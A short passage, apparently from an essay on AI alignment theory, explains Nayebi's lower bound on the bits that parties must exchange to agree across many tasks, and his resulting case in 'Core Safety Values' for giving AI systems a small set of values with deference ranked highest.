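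A billion messages is an upper limit, and nobody has shown that two parties need that many. Nayebi proved a lower bound: for some problems, N parties with M separate tasks must exchange on the order of M · N² · log(1/ε) bits. For two parties, that is a handful of bits for one task and millions of bits for a million tasks. Two computers could exchange millions of bits in moments, but a person answering yes-or-no questions could not. The lower bound holds even for parties with a common prior, so giving the learner the human's prior wouldn't remove the need to exchange this many bits. In *Core Safety Values*, Nayebi treats such limits as a reason to give AI systems a small set of values, with deference ranked highest, instead of trying to reach agreement about everything people care about.
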